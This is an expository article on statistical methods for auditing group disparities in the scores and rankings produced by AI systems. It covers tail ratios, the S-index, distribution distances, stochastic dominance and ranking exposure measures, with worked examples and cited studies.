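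Health researchers use tail averages in this way because many health disparities affect mainly people with extreme values. *High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall Regression* (2023) describes American survey data on cotinine, a marker of nicotine exposure. Four ethnic groups had about the same levels up to the 70th percentile, since most people don't smoke, but the gaps grew at higher percentiles. *Robust Estimation and Inference for Expected Shortfall Regression with Many Regressors* (2022) reports no significant difference between Asian and White people at the 75th percentile of a blood test for iron deficiency, and concludes that tail averages can be more effective when a disparity occurs only in the tail.

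Li and colleagues apply the method to the lower tail of birth weight, using data on about 1.5 million American boys born in 2022. After they adjusted for factors such as the mother's age, smoking and number of prenatal visits, the lightest 5% of Black babies averaged about 250 grams less than the lightest 5% of White babies. An auditor could similarly adjust for applicants' experience.

Tail averages have drawbacks too. They use few scores when the percentile is extreme, so they vary a lot between samples. A maximum score can also hide a disparity. If 6% of A and 10% of B receive the maximum of 100, the top 5% of each group average 100 and the gap is zero, but the tail ratio at 100 would show that B's members were 1.7 times as likely to get the maximum.

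### The S-index

Del Giudice proposed the S-index to describe both tails with a single number between −1 and 1. It starts from the proportion of people who belong to one group at three points on the scale: the lower extreme (p_L), the midpoint between the group means (p_M) and the upper extreme (p_U). The default extremes are three standard deviations below and above that midpoint. The formula is

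S = sgn[(p_L − p_M)(p_M − p_U)] × √(a_L × a_U),

a_L = |p_L − p_M| / [½ + (½ − p_M) sgn(p_L − p_M)],

a_U = |p_U − p_M| / [½ + (½ − p_M) sgn(p_U − p_M)],

where sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Each denominator is the largest change possible in that direction, so a_L and a_U run from 0 to 1.

If one group's proportion rises steadily along the scale, the other's falls, so their lines on a graph form an X and S is positive. If one group is over-represented at both ends, its line forms a U and S is negative. The shift case is X-shaped, with S = 0.43, and the spread case is U-shaped, with S = −0.66. In real data, Del Giudice reports an S of 1.00 for the heights of men and women, and −0.35 for the maths scores of 7,076 young Americans, with more men at both extremes.

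In the upper-tail case, S is zero. If the groups were the same size, about 83% of people at the upper extreme would belong to A, but the lower extreme and the middle are both evenly split, so a_L is 0, which makes the product 0. Del Giudice warns about this kind of result. Two personality traits in his data had small values of S even though men outnumbered women at the low end. This is a serious weakness for an auditor, because a system might easily underrate one group's best candidates and nobody else.

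The index also assumes that the groups are about equally common and that their scores are roughly bell-shaped. If A made up 90% of the sample in the shift case, S would fall from 0.43 to 0.27 with no change in how the system scored anyone. Weighting the groups equally would remove the first assumption but not the second. *Relative density clouds* notes that when distributions have several peaks or thick tails, the differences between groups can be too intricate for any summary index to capture, including tail ratios and S. S also needs thousands of people per group to detect anything but very large effects.

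### Counting or extrapolating?

When a sample has few people beyond the cut-off, a tail calculated from a curve fitted to the rest of the scores can be badly wrong. In the upper-tail case, a normal curve fitted to each group's mean and standard deviation gives a tail ratio of 1.2 at 60, where the true ratio is 1, and 1.5 at 70, where the true ratio is 3.7. As with the NELS:88 tests, counting is safer, and Del Giudice notes that researchers with large samples often do so.

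Extreme-value models use only the upper part of the data. The auditor picks a fairly high score u that plenty of people exceed, and models how the share falls off from there. In the simplest version the decline is exponential:

share at or above c ≈ share at or above u × exp[−(c − u)/m],

where m is the average amount by which the scores above u exceed it. In the upper-tail case with u = 60, m is 5.3 points for A and 3.1 for B, because B's best scores have been pulled down. The model gives a ratio of 3.6 at 70, very close to the truth. At 80, though, it gives nearly 13, when the true ratio is 5.8. More flexible versions add a parameter for how heavy the tail is, which can reduce this error, but they have to estimate it from the same few scores.

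Any extrapolation assumes that the pattern in the data continues beyond it. That assumption fails when scores pile up at a maximum or on round numbers, or when a system treats one group differently only above some point. If the system lowered B's scores only above 80, and nobody in the sample scored above 80, no model fitted to that sample could detect the disparity. With AI systems, it is usually better to score additional strong applications than to extrapolate. An auditor who writes the inputs can easily produce more of them, whereas the number of pupils available for a school survey is fixed.

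### Are tail measures worth the trouble?

Voracek, Mohr and Hagmann (2013) argue for tail ratios in *On the Importance of Tail Ratios for Psychological Science* because Cohen's d can miss imbalances in the tails, and these imbalances matter wherever something happens only past a threshold, as in selection or the onset of an illness.

One objection is that the cut-off is arbitrary. In the upper-tail case, an auditor could report a ratio of 1.0, 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8 by choosing a cut-off of 60, 65, 70 or 80. Voracek and colleagues proposed benchmarks for tail ratios, modelled on Cohen's for d, but Del Giudice thinks fixed benchmarks make even less sense for tail ratios than for d. He seems to be right, since the ratio in the shift case alone ranges from 1.3 to 3.7 between cut-offs of 50 and 90.

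Repeating the analysis at several cut-offs at least shows whether the conclusion depends on the cut-off chosen. Nghiem and colleagues did this in their study of résumé summaries, although their "tail" consisted of large differences between two summaries of the same résumé, not of high scores. They set the cut-off from noise, at the 95th percentile of the differences between repeated runs with the same name, and then measured how much more often changing the name produced a difference that large. With GPT-4o mini, changing the name produced large differences about as often as repeating the run did. With the three open models, changing the name produced them noticeably more often. The comparison between models came out the same at other cut-offs between the 50th and 99th percentiles.

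Tail ratios are also unstable. With 500 people per group in the upper-tail case, about 11 members of A and 3 of B would score 70 or above. The ratio would be 2.2 if B's count happened to be 5, and 11 if it happened to be 1. This is a good reason to publish the counts next to the ratio.

The last objection is that a large ratio can exaggerate a gap that affects hardly anyone. At a cut-off of 80 in the upper-tail case, the ratio is 5.8, but only about one in 900 members of B fall below the cut-off because of the disparity. If nobody uses that cut-off, the ratio is close to meaningless. But if a company receives 50,000 applications and interviews only people who score 80 or more, those one in 900 would otherwise have been interviewed, and the small effect on the average is irrelevant.

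### Letting the use of the score set the cut-off

That example suggests a less arbitrary way to choose the cut-off. If an organisation already has a pass mark, the auditor should use it. If it has a fixed number of places, the cut-off is a pooled percentile. An employer who interviews 50 of every 1,000 applicants needs the 95th percentile, calculated from the actual mix of applicants rather than the equal-sized groups an auditor might have created. Del Giudice also lists competition for jobs and minimum pass marks as situations where the tails matter more than the middle. A cut-off set by regulation may be a poor substitute. New York City's rules for hiring tools, for instance, use the median score, which would show no disparity in either the spread case or the upper-tail case.

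How the tool is used also determines which share to compare. People who score above a hiring tool's cut-off get interviews, but those who score above a fraud detector's cut-off face an investigation, so a group with a larger share above that cut-off is worse off.

A developer who sells a score to many customers may not know which cut-offs those customers will use. Scanlan (2013) charts the ratios of pass rates and fail rates at a series of cut-offs, and a developer could likewise publish the share of each group beyond each cut-off. It is best for an auditor to write down the cut-offs before looking at the scores, because an auditor who chooses afterwards can usually find one that makes the disparity look large or small.

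## What do comparisons of whole distributions add?

Tail ratios and quantile differences require the auditor to pick a cut-off or a percentile. Whole-distribution measures avoid that choice by comparing the groups' cumulative curves at every score and summarizing the result as one number, called a distance. The distance is zero only if the two curves coincide, which means parity at every threshold. With unlimited data, these measures would therefore detect the disparity in all three worked cases, but with realistic samples their ability to detect disparities varies a lot, and some are weak in the tails.

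### Four measures of the gap between two curves

Each group's cumulative curve shows the share of the group that a cut-off at each score from 0 to 100 would reject, rising from 0 to 1. The vertical gap between the curves at any score is the difference between the rejection rates of A and B at that cut-off.

In the shift case, B's curve lies above A's everywhere. In the spread case, the curves cross at 50, and the areas between them on either side are equal. In the upper-tail case, B's curve is above A's only at scores over 60.

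The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap:

KS = max |F_A(x) − F_B(x)|.

The Cramér-von Mises distance squares the gap and averages it over the people in the two groups combined:

CvM = ∫ [F_A(x) − F_B(x)]² dH(x),

where H is the cumulative curve of the pooled scores. The Anderson-Darling distance gives more weight to the tails:

AD = ∫ [F_A(x) − F_B(x)]² / {H(x)[1 − H(x)]} dH(x).

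The denominator is 0.25 at the pooled median but only about 0.01 at the 99th percentile, so the same gap counts about 25 times as much there. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between the curves:

W₁ = ∫ |F_A(x) − F_B(x)| dx.

For groups of equal size, the worked cases give these values:

| | Shift case | Spread case | Upper-tail case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.119 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
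| Cramér-von Mises | 0.0082 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| Anderson-Darling | 0.043 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Wasserstein-1 (points) | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.33 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the same in the spread and upper-tail cases because it depends only on the widest gap between the cumulative distributions. The Cramér-von Mises distance is about nine times as large in the spread case as in the upper-tail case, because the gap in the spread case extends over most of the scale. In the upper-tail case, the Cramér-von Mises distance is about 1/74 of its value in the shift case. The Anderson-Darling distance is about 1/18 of its shift value, a smaller drop because it gives more weight to the tails.

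*Fairness Through Matching* (2025) lists the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Wasserstein and total variation distances as measures of parity that don't depend on a threshold. Total variation is 1 minus the overlap of the two distributions, or the share of one group whose scores would have to change for its distribution to match the other group's. It doesn't measure how far those scores would have to move. Total variation is 0.12 in the shift case, 0.09 in the spread case and 0.04 in the upper-tail case.

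### How far would the scores have to move?

The Wasserstein-1 distance does take that into account. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, describe it as measuring horizontal discrepancies, because the area between the curves is also

W₁ = ∫ |Q_A(t) − Q_B(t)| dt,

the average absolute quantile difference over all percentiles. With two samples of equal size, an auditor can calculate it by sorting both and pairing the scores in order. If A's scores are 40, 55 and 70 and B's are 45, 55 and 60, the paired differences are 5, 0 and 10, so the distance is 5 points. The means differ by only 1.7 points, because one difference favours B and another favours A.

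When all the differences favour the same group, none cancel out, so the Wasserstein distance equals the difference in means. This happens in the shift case (3.0 points) and the upper-tail case (0.33 points). The two measures differ only in the spread case, where the difference in means is zero. The Wasserstein distance doesn't make the upper-tail disparity easier to notice, because with 500 people per group, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.8 points on average.

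Two related measures compare the distances between individual scores. Energy distance is

ED = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where X and X′ are random scores from A, and Y and Y′ are random scores from B. If the groups have the same distribution, scores from different groups are on average as far apart as scores from the same group, and the energy distance is zero. For a single score, it equals twice the integral of the squared gap between the curves, so it resembles the Cramér-von Mises distance but counts every point of the scale equally. It is 0.51 in the shift case, 0.10 in the spread case and 0.02 in the upper-tail case.

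Maximum mean discrepancy replaces distance with a measure of similarity, k, called a kernel:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y).

A common kernel is exp[−(x − y)²/γ²], where the auditor chooses γ to set how close two scores must be to count as similar. Ramdas and colleagues explain that every kernel has a corresponding measure of distance that makes the two statistics equivalent. Both are mainly useful for outputs with many dimensions, such as embeddings of texts, and add little to the simpler measures for a single score. Estimates of the Wasserstein distance become less accurate as dimensions are added, while the error in estimates of maximum mean discrepancy shrinks with sample size at the same rate regardless of the number of dimensions.

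### Why can a test for any difference miss the tails?

Goldman and Kaplan (2017), in *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values*, consider testing whether 20 numbers come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 when five of them exceed one million. Any one of the five disproves the hypothesis, yet the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does not reject it even at the 10% level. The test also does not reject it when 500 of 200,000 numbers exceed one million, because the largest gap between the cumulative distribution curves is then only 0.0025.

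The test applies the same standard to a gap wherever it occurs, although chance produces much larger gaps in the middle of the distribution than in the tails. At a score with a share F of the group below it, the sample's cumulative curve has a variance of F(1 − F)/n, where n is the sample size. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that this variance approaches zero in the tails, so the largest gap mostly reflects differences near the centre.

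In the upper-tail case with 500 people per group, the gap of 0.044 at a score of 65 is about 3.4 times its standard error, which would be strong evidence if the auditor had chosen that cut-off in advance. A gap of 0.044 at the median would be only 1.4 times its standard error. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test requires a gap of about 0.086, whether it is at 65 or at the median, so it would nearly always miss the disparity.

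*Weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (Chicheportiche and Bouchaud, 2012) corrects for this by dividing the gap at each percentile u by √[u(1 − u)], which makes the test equally sensitive everywhere. But because the test now covers the extremes too, the largest weighted gap has to reach about 3.4 standard errors in a sample of 1,000, and 3.7 in a sample of a million. The paper derives these thresholds for comparing one sample with a known curve. If similar ones apply to two samples, an auditor with 500 people per group would have roughly an even chance of detecting the upper-tail case.

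The Anderson-Darling test is a more familiar alternative. *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019) compares it with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on scores from FRStat, a program that measures the similarity of fingerprints. In simulations, the Anderson-Darling test clearly rejected the curve proposed for the scores, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test lacked the power to detect the same departures in the tails.

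The Anderson-Darling test still averages over everyone, so it dilutes a disparity that affects only the top 7% of a group. With 500 people per group, it would usually miss the upper-tail case. It would probably detect the spread case more often than not, but a variance ratio needs only about half as many people as the Anderson-Darling test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A test for every possible difference is less sensitive to a particular one than a test designed for it.

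Goldman and Kaplan also examine where distributions differ, which is more useful than knowing only whether they differ. An auditor who tests many percentiles separately at the 5% level might have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. They prove that the auditor can avoid this problem by using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and marking every score at which the gap exceeds the critical value. The chance of marking even one score wrongly then stays at 5% or below. Their own method gives the same guarantee but spreads its sensitivity evenly across the distribution. The Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling tests can't locate a difference, because they add up the gaps before testing them.

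### Averaging the disparity over every cut-off

A distance between curves may seem remote from decisions about people, but Becker and colleagues show that the Wasserstein-1 distance has a simple meaning. For each cut-off, take the difference between the two groups' pass rates, ignoring its sign. The average over all cut-offs on a scale of length L is

average disparity = (1/L) ∫ |P(S > s | A) − P(S > s | B)| ds = W₁/L.

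On a scale from 0 to 100, the pass rates at a randomly chosen cut-off therefore differ by an average of 3.0 percentage points in the shift case, 1.6 in the spread case and 0.33 in the upper-tail case. Becker and colleagues also prove that the average disparity is never smaller than the difference in means divided by L. A large gap in means therefore guarantees a large average disparity, but the average disparity can also be large when the gap in means is small.

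This interpretation suits scores whose cut-offs change. *findr* (2026) points out that lenders move their thresholds as their capacity to lend, appetite for risk and regulatory requirements change. It therefore adds the Wasserstein-1 distance between groups as a penalty when training a credit model, so that the correction doesn't depend on one threshold.

But few organisations are equally likely to use every cut-off. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) notes that people usually have some idea which thresholds are more likely, even if they don't know the exact one. Giving more weight to the likely cut-offs can change the comparison. If an employer's cut-off could be anywhere from 60 to 80, the average disparity would be 1.7 percentage points in the upper-tail case and 1.9 in the shift case, whereas over the whole scale the shift case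 looks nine times as bad.

The Wasserstein distance also depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the developer in the upper-tail case shrinks the distance between 60 and every score above it to a quarter of its original size, so that 80 becomes 65. The ranking of applicants doesn't change, and an employer who adjusts the cut-off accordingly selects the same people, but the Wasserstein distance falls from 0.33 to 0.08 points. Becker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could hide a disparity this way. An honest developer might also report different distances for a model's probabilities and for the same probabilities on a logarithmic scale.

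They propose a standardized version that weights each cut-off by how many people have that score:

standardized disparity = ∫ |F_A(s) − F_B(s)| f(s) ds,

where f is the density of everybody's scores. This amounts to choosing a random person and using that person's score as the cut-off. Any transformation that preserves the ranking leaves it unchanged. With groups of equal size, it is 8.4 percentage points in the shift case, 2.9 in the spread case and 0.4 in the upper-tail case. If the curves don't cross, it is simply the probability of superiority minus 0.5.

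The standardized Wasserstein distance resists rescaling but is less sensitive to differences in the tails, where there are few people. The ordinary distance is about 1/9 as large in the upper-tail case as in the shift case, while the standardized distance is about 1/23 as large. The standardized version is better for comparing models that use different scales, but the ordinary one is better when differences in the original units matter, as with a salary estimate.

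Both versions ignore the sign of each difference, so Becker and colleagues also divide the total into a part that favours one group and a part that favours the other. The disparity is entirely against group B in the shift and upper-tail cases, and split evenly between the two groups in the spread case.

### What did Becker and colleagues find in real data?

Becker and colleagues tested the standardized measure on three public datasets. Most of their results compare only people with the same eventual outcome, such as borrowers who repaid, so that real differences in risk between the groups don't count as disparity. They shuffled the group labels 1,000 times to check whether the disparities could have arisen by chance.

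The first dataset contains COMPAS scores, which American courts have used to predict reoffending, for 7,214 defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were on average 16 percentage points less likely than White defendants to score on the favourable side of a cut-off. The gap was 15 points among those who reoffended. All of the disparity in both comparisons was against Black defendants.

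The second experiment shows why the direction matters. Among people who were good risks, a model trained on German credit data gave women lower scores than men. The average disparity was 8.3 percentage points, 99% of it against women. After the researchers removed sex from the model's inputs, the disparity fell to 4.8 points, but 93% of it was now in women's favour. Without the direction, the disparity against women would have appeared to shrink by about 40%. But the reversed disparity was not statistically significant, as the test set contained only about 300 people.

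The third dataset, Adult, has records of 32,561 Americans, and the models predict whether each person earns more than $50,000. Among high earners, a logistic regression's average disparity was 10.7 points, all of it against women. Removing sex from its inputs reduced the disparity to 6.9 points. XGBoost, a more flexible model, had a disparity of 5.7 points even with sex included.

Becker and colleagues use these experiments to argue against fairness measures based on ROC curves. A ROC curve plots the share of people with a good outcome who pass against the share of people with a bad outcome who pass, as the cut-off moves. It shows how well a score separates the two outcomes within a group. Subtracting three points from everybody in B would not change their order, so B's ROC curve would stay the same. Comparing the groups' curves therefore can't detect a disparity like the one in the shift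 case.

For the COMPAS scores, the average difference between the two groups' ROC curves was 1.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In the Adult data, the difference was 5 points, almost all in women's favour. But at every cut-off applied to both sexes, women were less likely to pass than men with the same outcome.

The argument is weaker against cross-ROC measures, which compare good outcomes in one group with bad outcomes in the other. These measures showed large disparities against Black defendants in the COMPAS data and against women in the Adult data. They missed the disparity only in artificial data, where the researchers moved the scores for good outcomes far enough from those for bad outcomes to separate the two well in both groups. This still shows that cross-ROC measures can miss a disparity, whereas Becker and colleagues prove that zero disparity within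 both outcomes implies zero difference on both kinds of ROC measure.

All three researchers work for SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, so their employer has an interest in how people measure disparity in credit scores. Their proofs, data and code are public, which makes this less of a concern.

### Placing one group in the other's ranks

A relative distribution keeps more detail than a distance. To build one, a researcher finds the percentile that each member of group B would occupy in group A. If the groups have the same distribution, 10% of B falls into each tenth of A.

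Mark Handcock and Martina Morris developed the relative distribution method for the social sciences. They explain it in *Relative Distribution* (2003), an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Social Science Research Methods*, using the earnings of Americans who worked full time throughout 1997. About 20% of women had earnings in the range of the lowest-paid tenth of men, and less than 5% had earnings in the range of the highest-paid tenth. About 75% of women earned less than the median man.

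The three worked cases look quite different from each other in this form:

| Share of B in A's | Bottom tenth | Fifth tenth | Ninth tenth | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift case | 16.3% | 9.9% | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Spread case | 14.3% | 8.4% | 9.9% | 14.3% |
| Upper-tail case | 10.0% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 7.1% |

In the upper-tail case, the members missing from the top tenth are in the next tenth down. An auditor can see immediately which applicants the system affects, and can explain the table to someone unfamiliar with cumulative curves.

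The method can also separate a shift from a difference in shape. When Handcock and Morris multiplied women's earnings by about 1.4 to match the medians, the relative distribution became nearly flat, so most of the difference was a general shift. The remaining difference was a small shortage of women in the lower tail and a small surplus in the upper tail.

Jann (2021), in *Relative distribution analysis in Stata*, describes a polarization index for the differences in shape. After matching the medians, it measures how far B's members are from the middle of A's ranks:

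polarization = 4 × E|r − 0.5| − 1,

where r is a member's rank in A, from 0 to 1. The index is 0 if the shapes are the same and positive if B is more spread out. It also splits into separate indices for the lower and upper halves. In the spread case, both halves score 0.12. In the upper-tail case, the lower half scores 0 and the upper half −0.03, which locates the difference in a way that the variance ratio can't. The value is very small, though, so an auditor would need a large sample to distinguish it from zero.

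You can match two groups' medians by adding a constant to one group's values or by multiplying those values by a constant. Jann considers multiplication more natural for quantities that can only be positive, such as wages. For a score from 0 to 100, adding a constant is usually easier to interpret. The two methods can leave different amounts of the disparity to be explained by the shape of the distributions, so auditors should report which one they used.

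### At which score does the advantage change sides?

A stochastically dominates B if the share of A above every cut-off is at least as large as the share of B, and is larger for at least one cut-off. No employer could then favour B by changing the cut-off. A dominates B in the shift and upper-tail cases, but neither group dominates in the spread case, because the curves cross at 50.

A higher mean doesn't imply stochastic dominance, which requires scores at least as high at every percentile. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2016) compares two groups with normally distributed scores. The first has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.337 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Despite its higher mean, the second group scores lower at every percentile below the 25th.

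One measure of the departure from dominance is the share of percentiles at which the usual order reverses, which is 25% in their example. They also describe an earlier index, based on work by Leshno and Levy, which is the share of the area between the curves where the order is reversed. *Almost Dominance* (2023) develops estimates and tests for shares of this kind. The two measures can differ considerably. If A has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and B has a mean of 47 and a standard deviation of 12, B is ahead at about 7% of percentiles, but those percentiles account for only 2% of the area. Rescaling the scores can change the share of the area but not the share of percentiles.

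No sample can prove that one group dominates another, because a tiny difference in the far tail could reverse the order there. A test that fails to reject dominance doesn't establish it. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues recommend testing whether dominance nearly holds. An audit can also test dominance only over a fixed range of scores, which works well if the range covers every cut-off anyone might plausibly use.

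When the curves do cross, the crossing point tells an employer which cut-offs favour which group. Kulinskaya and Hoaglin (2025), in *Point and interval estimators of a changepoint in stochastical dominance*, give a formula for two distributions of the same shape:

crossing point = μ_B + (μ_A − μ_B) / (1 − σ_A/σ_B).

This extends the earlier calculation for normal groups and gives the same crossing at 65 in the example with means of 50 and 47. Kulinskaya and Hoaglin argue that the crossing point is more informative than a standardized mean difference when the means are equal but the spreads differ.

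The estimate is unreliable when the standard deviations are close, because the denominator is close to zero. In Kulinskaya and Hoaglin's simulations, 50 people per group were enough when one standard deviation was 70% of the other or less. When the ratio was 90%, the average error was 57% of the true value with 100 people per group and 8% with 500. In most school tests, the two standard deviations are even closer.

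The formula can also give a crossing that doesn't exist. In the upper-tail case, it uses the means and standard deviations to place a crossing at about 44, with lower cut-offs favouring B, but no cut-off actually favours B. An auditor who has the individual scores can avoid this error by finding where the observed curves cross, as *A General Theory of Nonparametric Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2026) proposes for comparing medical treatments. This method doesn't assume a particular shape, but it is imprecise when the curves cross at a shallow angle. In the spread case with 500 people per group, the 95% interval for the crossing at 50 would run from about 41 to 59.

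### Does a single distance hide too much?

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.044 in both the spread and upper-tail cases, even though a cut-off of 70 favours B in the spread case and A in the upper-tail case. Swapping the two groups leaves all of these distances unchanged, so none of them shows which group is worse off.

Splitting the distance into a part for each group fixes the second problem but not always the first. Suppose a system lowered every score in B by a third of a point. The Wasserstein distance would be 0.33, all of it against B, as in the upper-tail case. The uniform reduction would hardly matter to anyone, while the upper-tail case removes nearly three quarters of B's members from the range above 70.

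A plot makes them easy to tell apart. The auditor can draw the vertical gap at each cut-off or the quantile difference at each percentile. *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (2022) offers a similar graph for deciding which of two samples tends to have larger values. Goldman and Kaplan's method can then mark the parts of the gap that are too large to be due to chance.

A developer who compares 200 versions of a model can't study 200 plots, and a training algorithm needs a number to minimise. A distance is useful in both cases, and for deciding which versions deserve a closer look. But if the score is used to select only a few people from the top, the plot is worth checking even when the distance is small, because the upper-tail case has the smallest distance, or is tied for smallest, in every row of the table of distances.

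## What changes when outputs are rankings or graded ratings?

Means, standard deviations and Wasserstein distances all involve subtracting one score from another, which makes sense only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts. This is true of salary estimates but may not be true of a model judge's ratings from 1 to 10, where going from 8 to 9 may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 4 to 5. A ranking gives only the order of the items, without the size of the gaps between them.

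### Stretching the top of a scale

Suppose a system scores three members of group A at 50, 60 and 70, and three members of group B at 40, 55 and 76. The developer then quadruples every distance above 70, so that 76 becomes 94 and the other scores stay the same. Nobody changes places, but the statistics change a lot:

| | Original scale | Stretched scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of A | 60 | 60 |
| Mean of B | 57 | 63 |
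| d (A − B) | 0.21 | −0.14 |
| Variance ratio (B ÷ A) | 3.3 | 7.8 |

B was three points behind on average and is now three points ahead. Such a reversal can happen only if the groups' cumulative curves cross. If one group stochastically dominates the other, it has the higher mean on every scale that keeps people in the same order, so stretching the scale could not reverse the disparity in the shift case or the upper-tail case. In the spread case, where the means are equal, doubling every distance above 60 would put B half a point ahead, and doubling every distance below 40 would put A half a point ahead.

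School tests have the same problem. Nielsen, in *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, points out that raising a score on the SAT, an American admissions test, from 400 to 500 is the same improvement as raising it from 600 to 700 only if the scale has equal steps. If the steps are unequal, a difference in means may even have the wrong sign.

Changing the scale may change the size of a gap even when it can't reverse the sign. Ho and Reardon (2012) report in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories* that plausible changes of scale can move d by more than 0.10, and 0.10 is a third of the disparity in the shift case. Trends are especially vulnerable because a gap usually changes by much less than its own size from one year or system version to the next.

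### A gap measure that uses only the order

One solution is to start from the probability of superiority, which depends only on who scores above whom, and convert it to the units of d:

V = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P),

where P is the probability of superiority and Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on a standard normal curve. In the example with six people, A's member has the higher score in five of the nine possible pairs, both before and after the stretch, so V is 0.20 on either scale. V equals d if both groups are normal, even when their spreads differ, as long as d's denominator averages the two variances equally. It also equals the d that an auditor would get after any rescaling that made both groups normal.

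This makes V useful for comparing gaps across scales. *Metric-free measures of test score trends and gaps with policy-relevant examples* (Ho and Haertel, 2006) uses measures of this kind to compare the gap between Hispanic and White pupils in four Californian testing programmes. An auditor could similarly compare the gap in a judge's grades from 1 to 5 with the gap in a hiring tool's scores from 0 to 100.

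Like the probability of superiority, though, V misses disparities away from the centre.

### How cut-offs shape "percentage proficient"

Many official reports on schools omit average scores. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, a former American education law, for example, states sorted pupils into levels such as "basic", "proficient" and "advanced", then reported the percentage who were proficient. In a chapter of Dorans and Cook's *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement* (2016), Edward Haertel and Andrew Ho call such figures derived scores and argue that they need validation separate from the test's. They say that comparing the percentage of proficient pupils between groups, or tracking the gap over time, is common but problematic.

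The shift case shows why tracking the gap in pass rates is a problem. With a pass mark of 60, the gap is 6.2 percentage points. If everyone's score rises by 10 points, the gap grows to 11.8 percentage points, as it would if the pass mark fell to 50. B is still three points behind, but anyone tracking pass rates would conclude that the disparity had nearly doubled.

Converting each pass rate into a position on a normal curve, as Scanlan recommends, removes this effect if both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread. Real scores don't meet these conditions well enough. On the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), an American national test, Ho and Reardon found that the converted gap still depended substantially on the pass mark.

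Several cut-offs together work much better than one. Ho and Reardon reduced full sets of scores to the share of each group in each of four categories, then tried to recover V from those shares. The simplest method, which counts ties as half, underestimated large gaps by almost 10%. Better methods fit a smooth curve, assuming that some rescaling of the scores would make both groups' distributions normal. Ho and Reardon also tried the methods on 490 real gaps between White and Black pupils, typically about 0.75 in size. The best methods had a typical error of about 0.01 when the three cut-offs were well placed and just under 0.03 when all were high.

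An auditor who has only a few categories can still estimate an average gap fairly accurately, but the differences within each category are lost. Haertel and Ho note the paradox that sorting scores into levels removes information while the labels seem to add meaning. If a hiring tool shows recruiters "recommended" for every score above 60, applicants who scored 61 and 95 look the same, and a disparity between groups among applicants scoring in the nineties disappears from the data.

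### One ranked list, three measures

Recruitment software often shows a ranked list of candidates instead of scores. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that recruiters give the top candidates much more attention, whether or not they hire them, so measures designed for yes-or-no decisions don't fully suit rankings.

Suppose a tool ranks 20 candidates, ten from each group, and a human panel has judged five candidates in each group to be qualified. Reading from first place to last, with capital letters for the qualified candidates, the list is:

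B A A a A B B B b a a a B A A b b b b a

The simplest measure is the ratio of a group's share of the top k places to its share of the pool. Group B makes up half of the pool but has only one of the top five places, so its share is 0.4 times what it would be under equal treatment. In the top ten, B has five places, and the ratio is 1.

Exposure gives every place a weight that falls with rank, to reflect how much attention candidates there receive. A common choice is

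weight = 1 / log₂(rank + 1),

which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.39 for fifth and 0.23 for twentieth. Averaged over its ten members, each group has an exposure of 0.352. B's candidate in first place makes up for the four A candidates who come next.

Pairwise measures use the panel's judgements. According to *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026), a ranking is fair in this sense if it doesn't systematically place members of the disadvantaged group below less-qualified members of the other group. Here, the qualified candidate ranks higher in 18 of the 25 pairs of a qualified member of B and an unqualified member of A, and in 23 of the 25 pairs of a qualified member of A and an unqualified member of B.

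| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top 5 | 80% | 20% |
| Share of top 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Average exposure | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| Qualified members ranked above unqualified members of the other group | 92% | 72% |

An auditor could truthfully report either a large disparity or none.

### Which ranking measures look at the tail?

The share of the top k is a tail measure. Like a tail ratio with a pooled percentile as the cut-off, it depends on where the cut-off is set, and moving k from 5 to 10 makes the disparity disappear. Pairwise accuracy is an average, so wrongly swapping the candidates in 18th and 19th place counts as much as wrongly swapping those in first and second.

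Exposure is somewhere in between, depending on the weights. If the weight is 1/rank, which falls faster than the logarithmic weight, B has 6% more exposure than A. If the weight drops by the same amount at each step down the list, A has more exposure, because its average rank is 9.6 and B's is 11.4. The length of the list matters too. With 1,000 candidates, the logarithmic weights give the first ten places less than 4% of the total exposure, so the measure is close to an ordinary average. If recruiters read only the first ten names, it would be better to give the other 990 places no weight.

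The measures also differ in whether they consider merit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that exposure uses only group membership, and reports it alongside a pairwise error calculated for each group from known skill scores. If one group has more qualified candidates, equal exposure may require ranking some of them below unqualified ones. *What's in a Query* (2025) includes a measure that divides each group's average exposure by its average relevance, which allows for such differences but requires a trustworthy measure of relevance. The paper also warns that summing the gaps between attention and relevance across everyone can hide severe unfairness to a few people, so it measures the worst case instead.

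*Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) makes the related criticism that group comparisons can't show how much of the total inequality in exposure is between groups and how much is within them. In the list of 20, all of the inequality is within groups. The paper also argues that researchers who report only one metric can't tell whether their ranking of competing methods would change if they changed the metric's settings.

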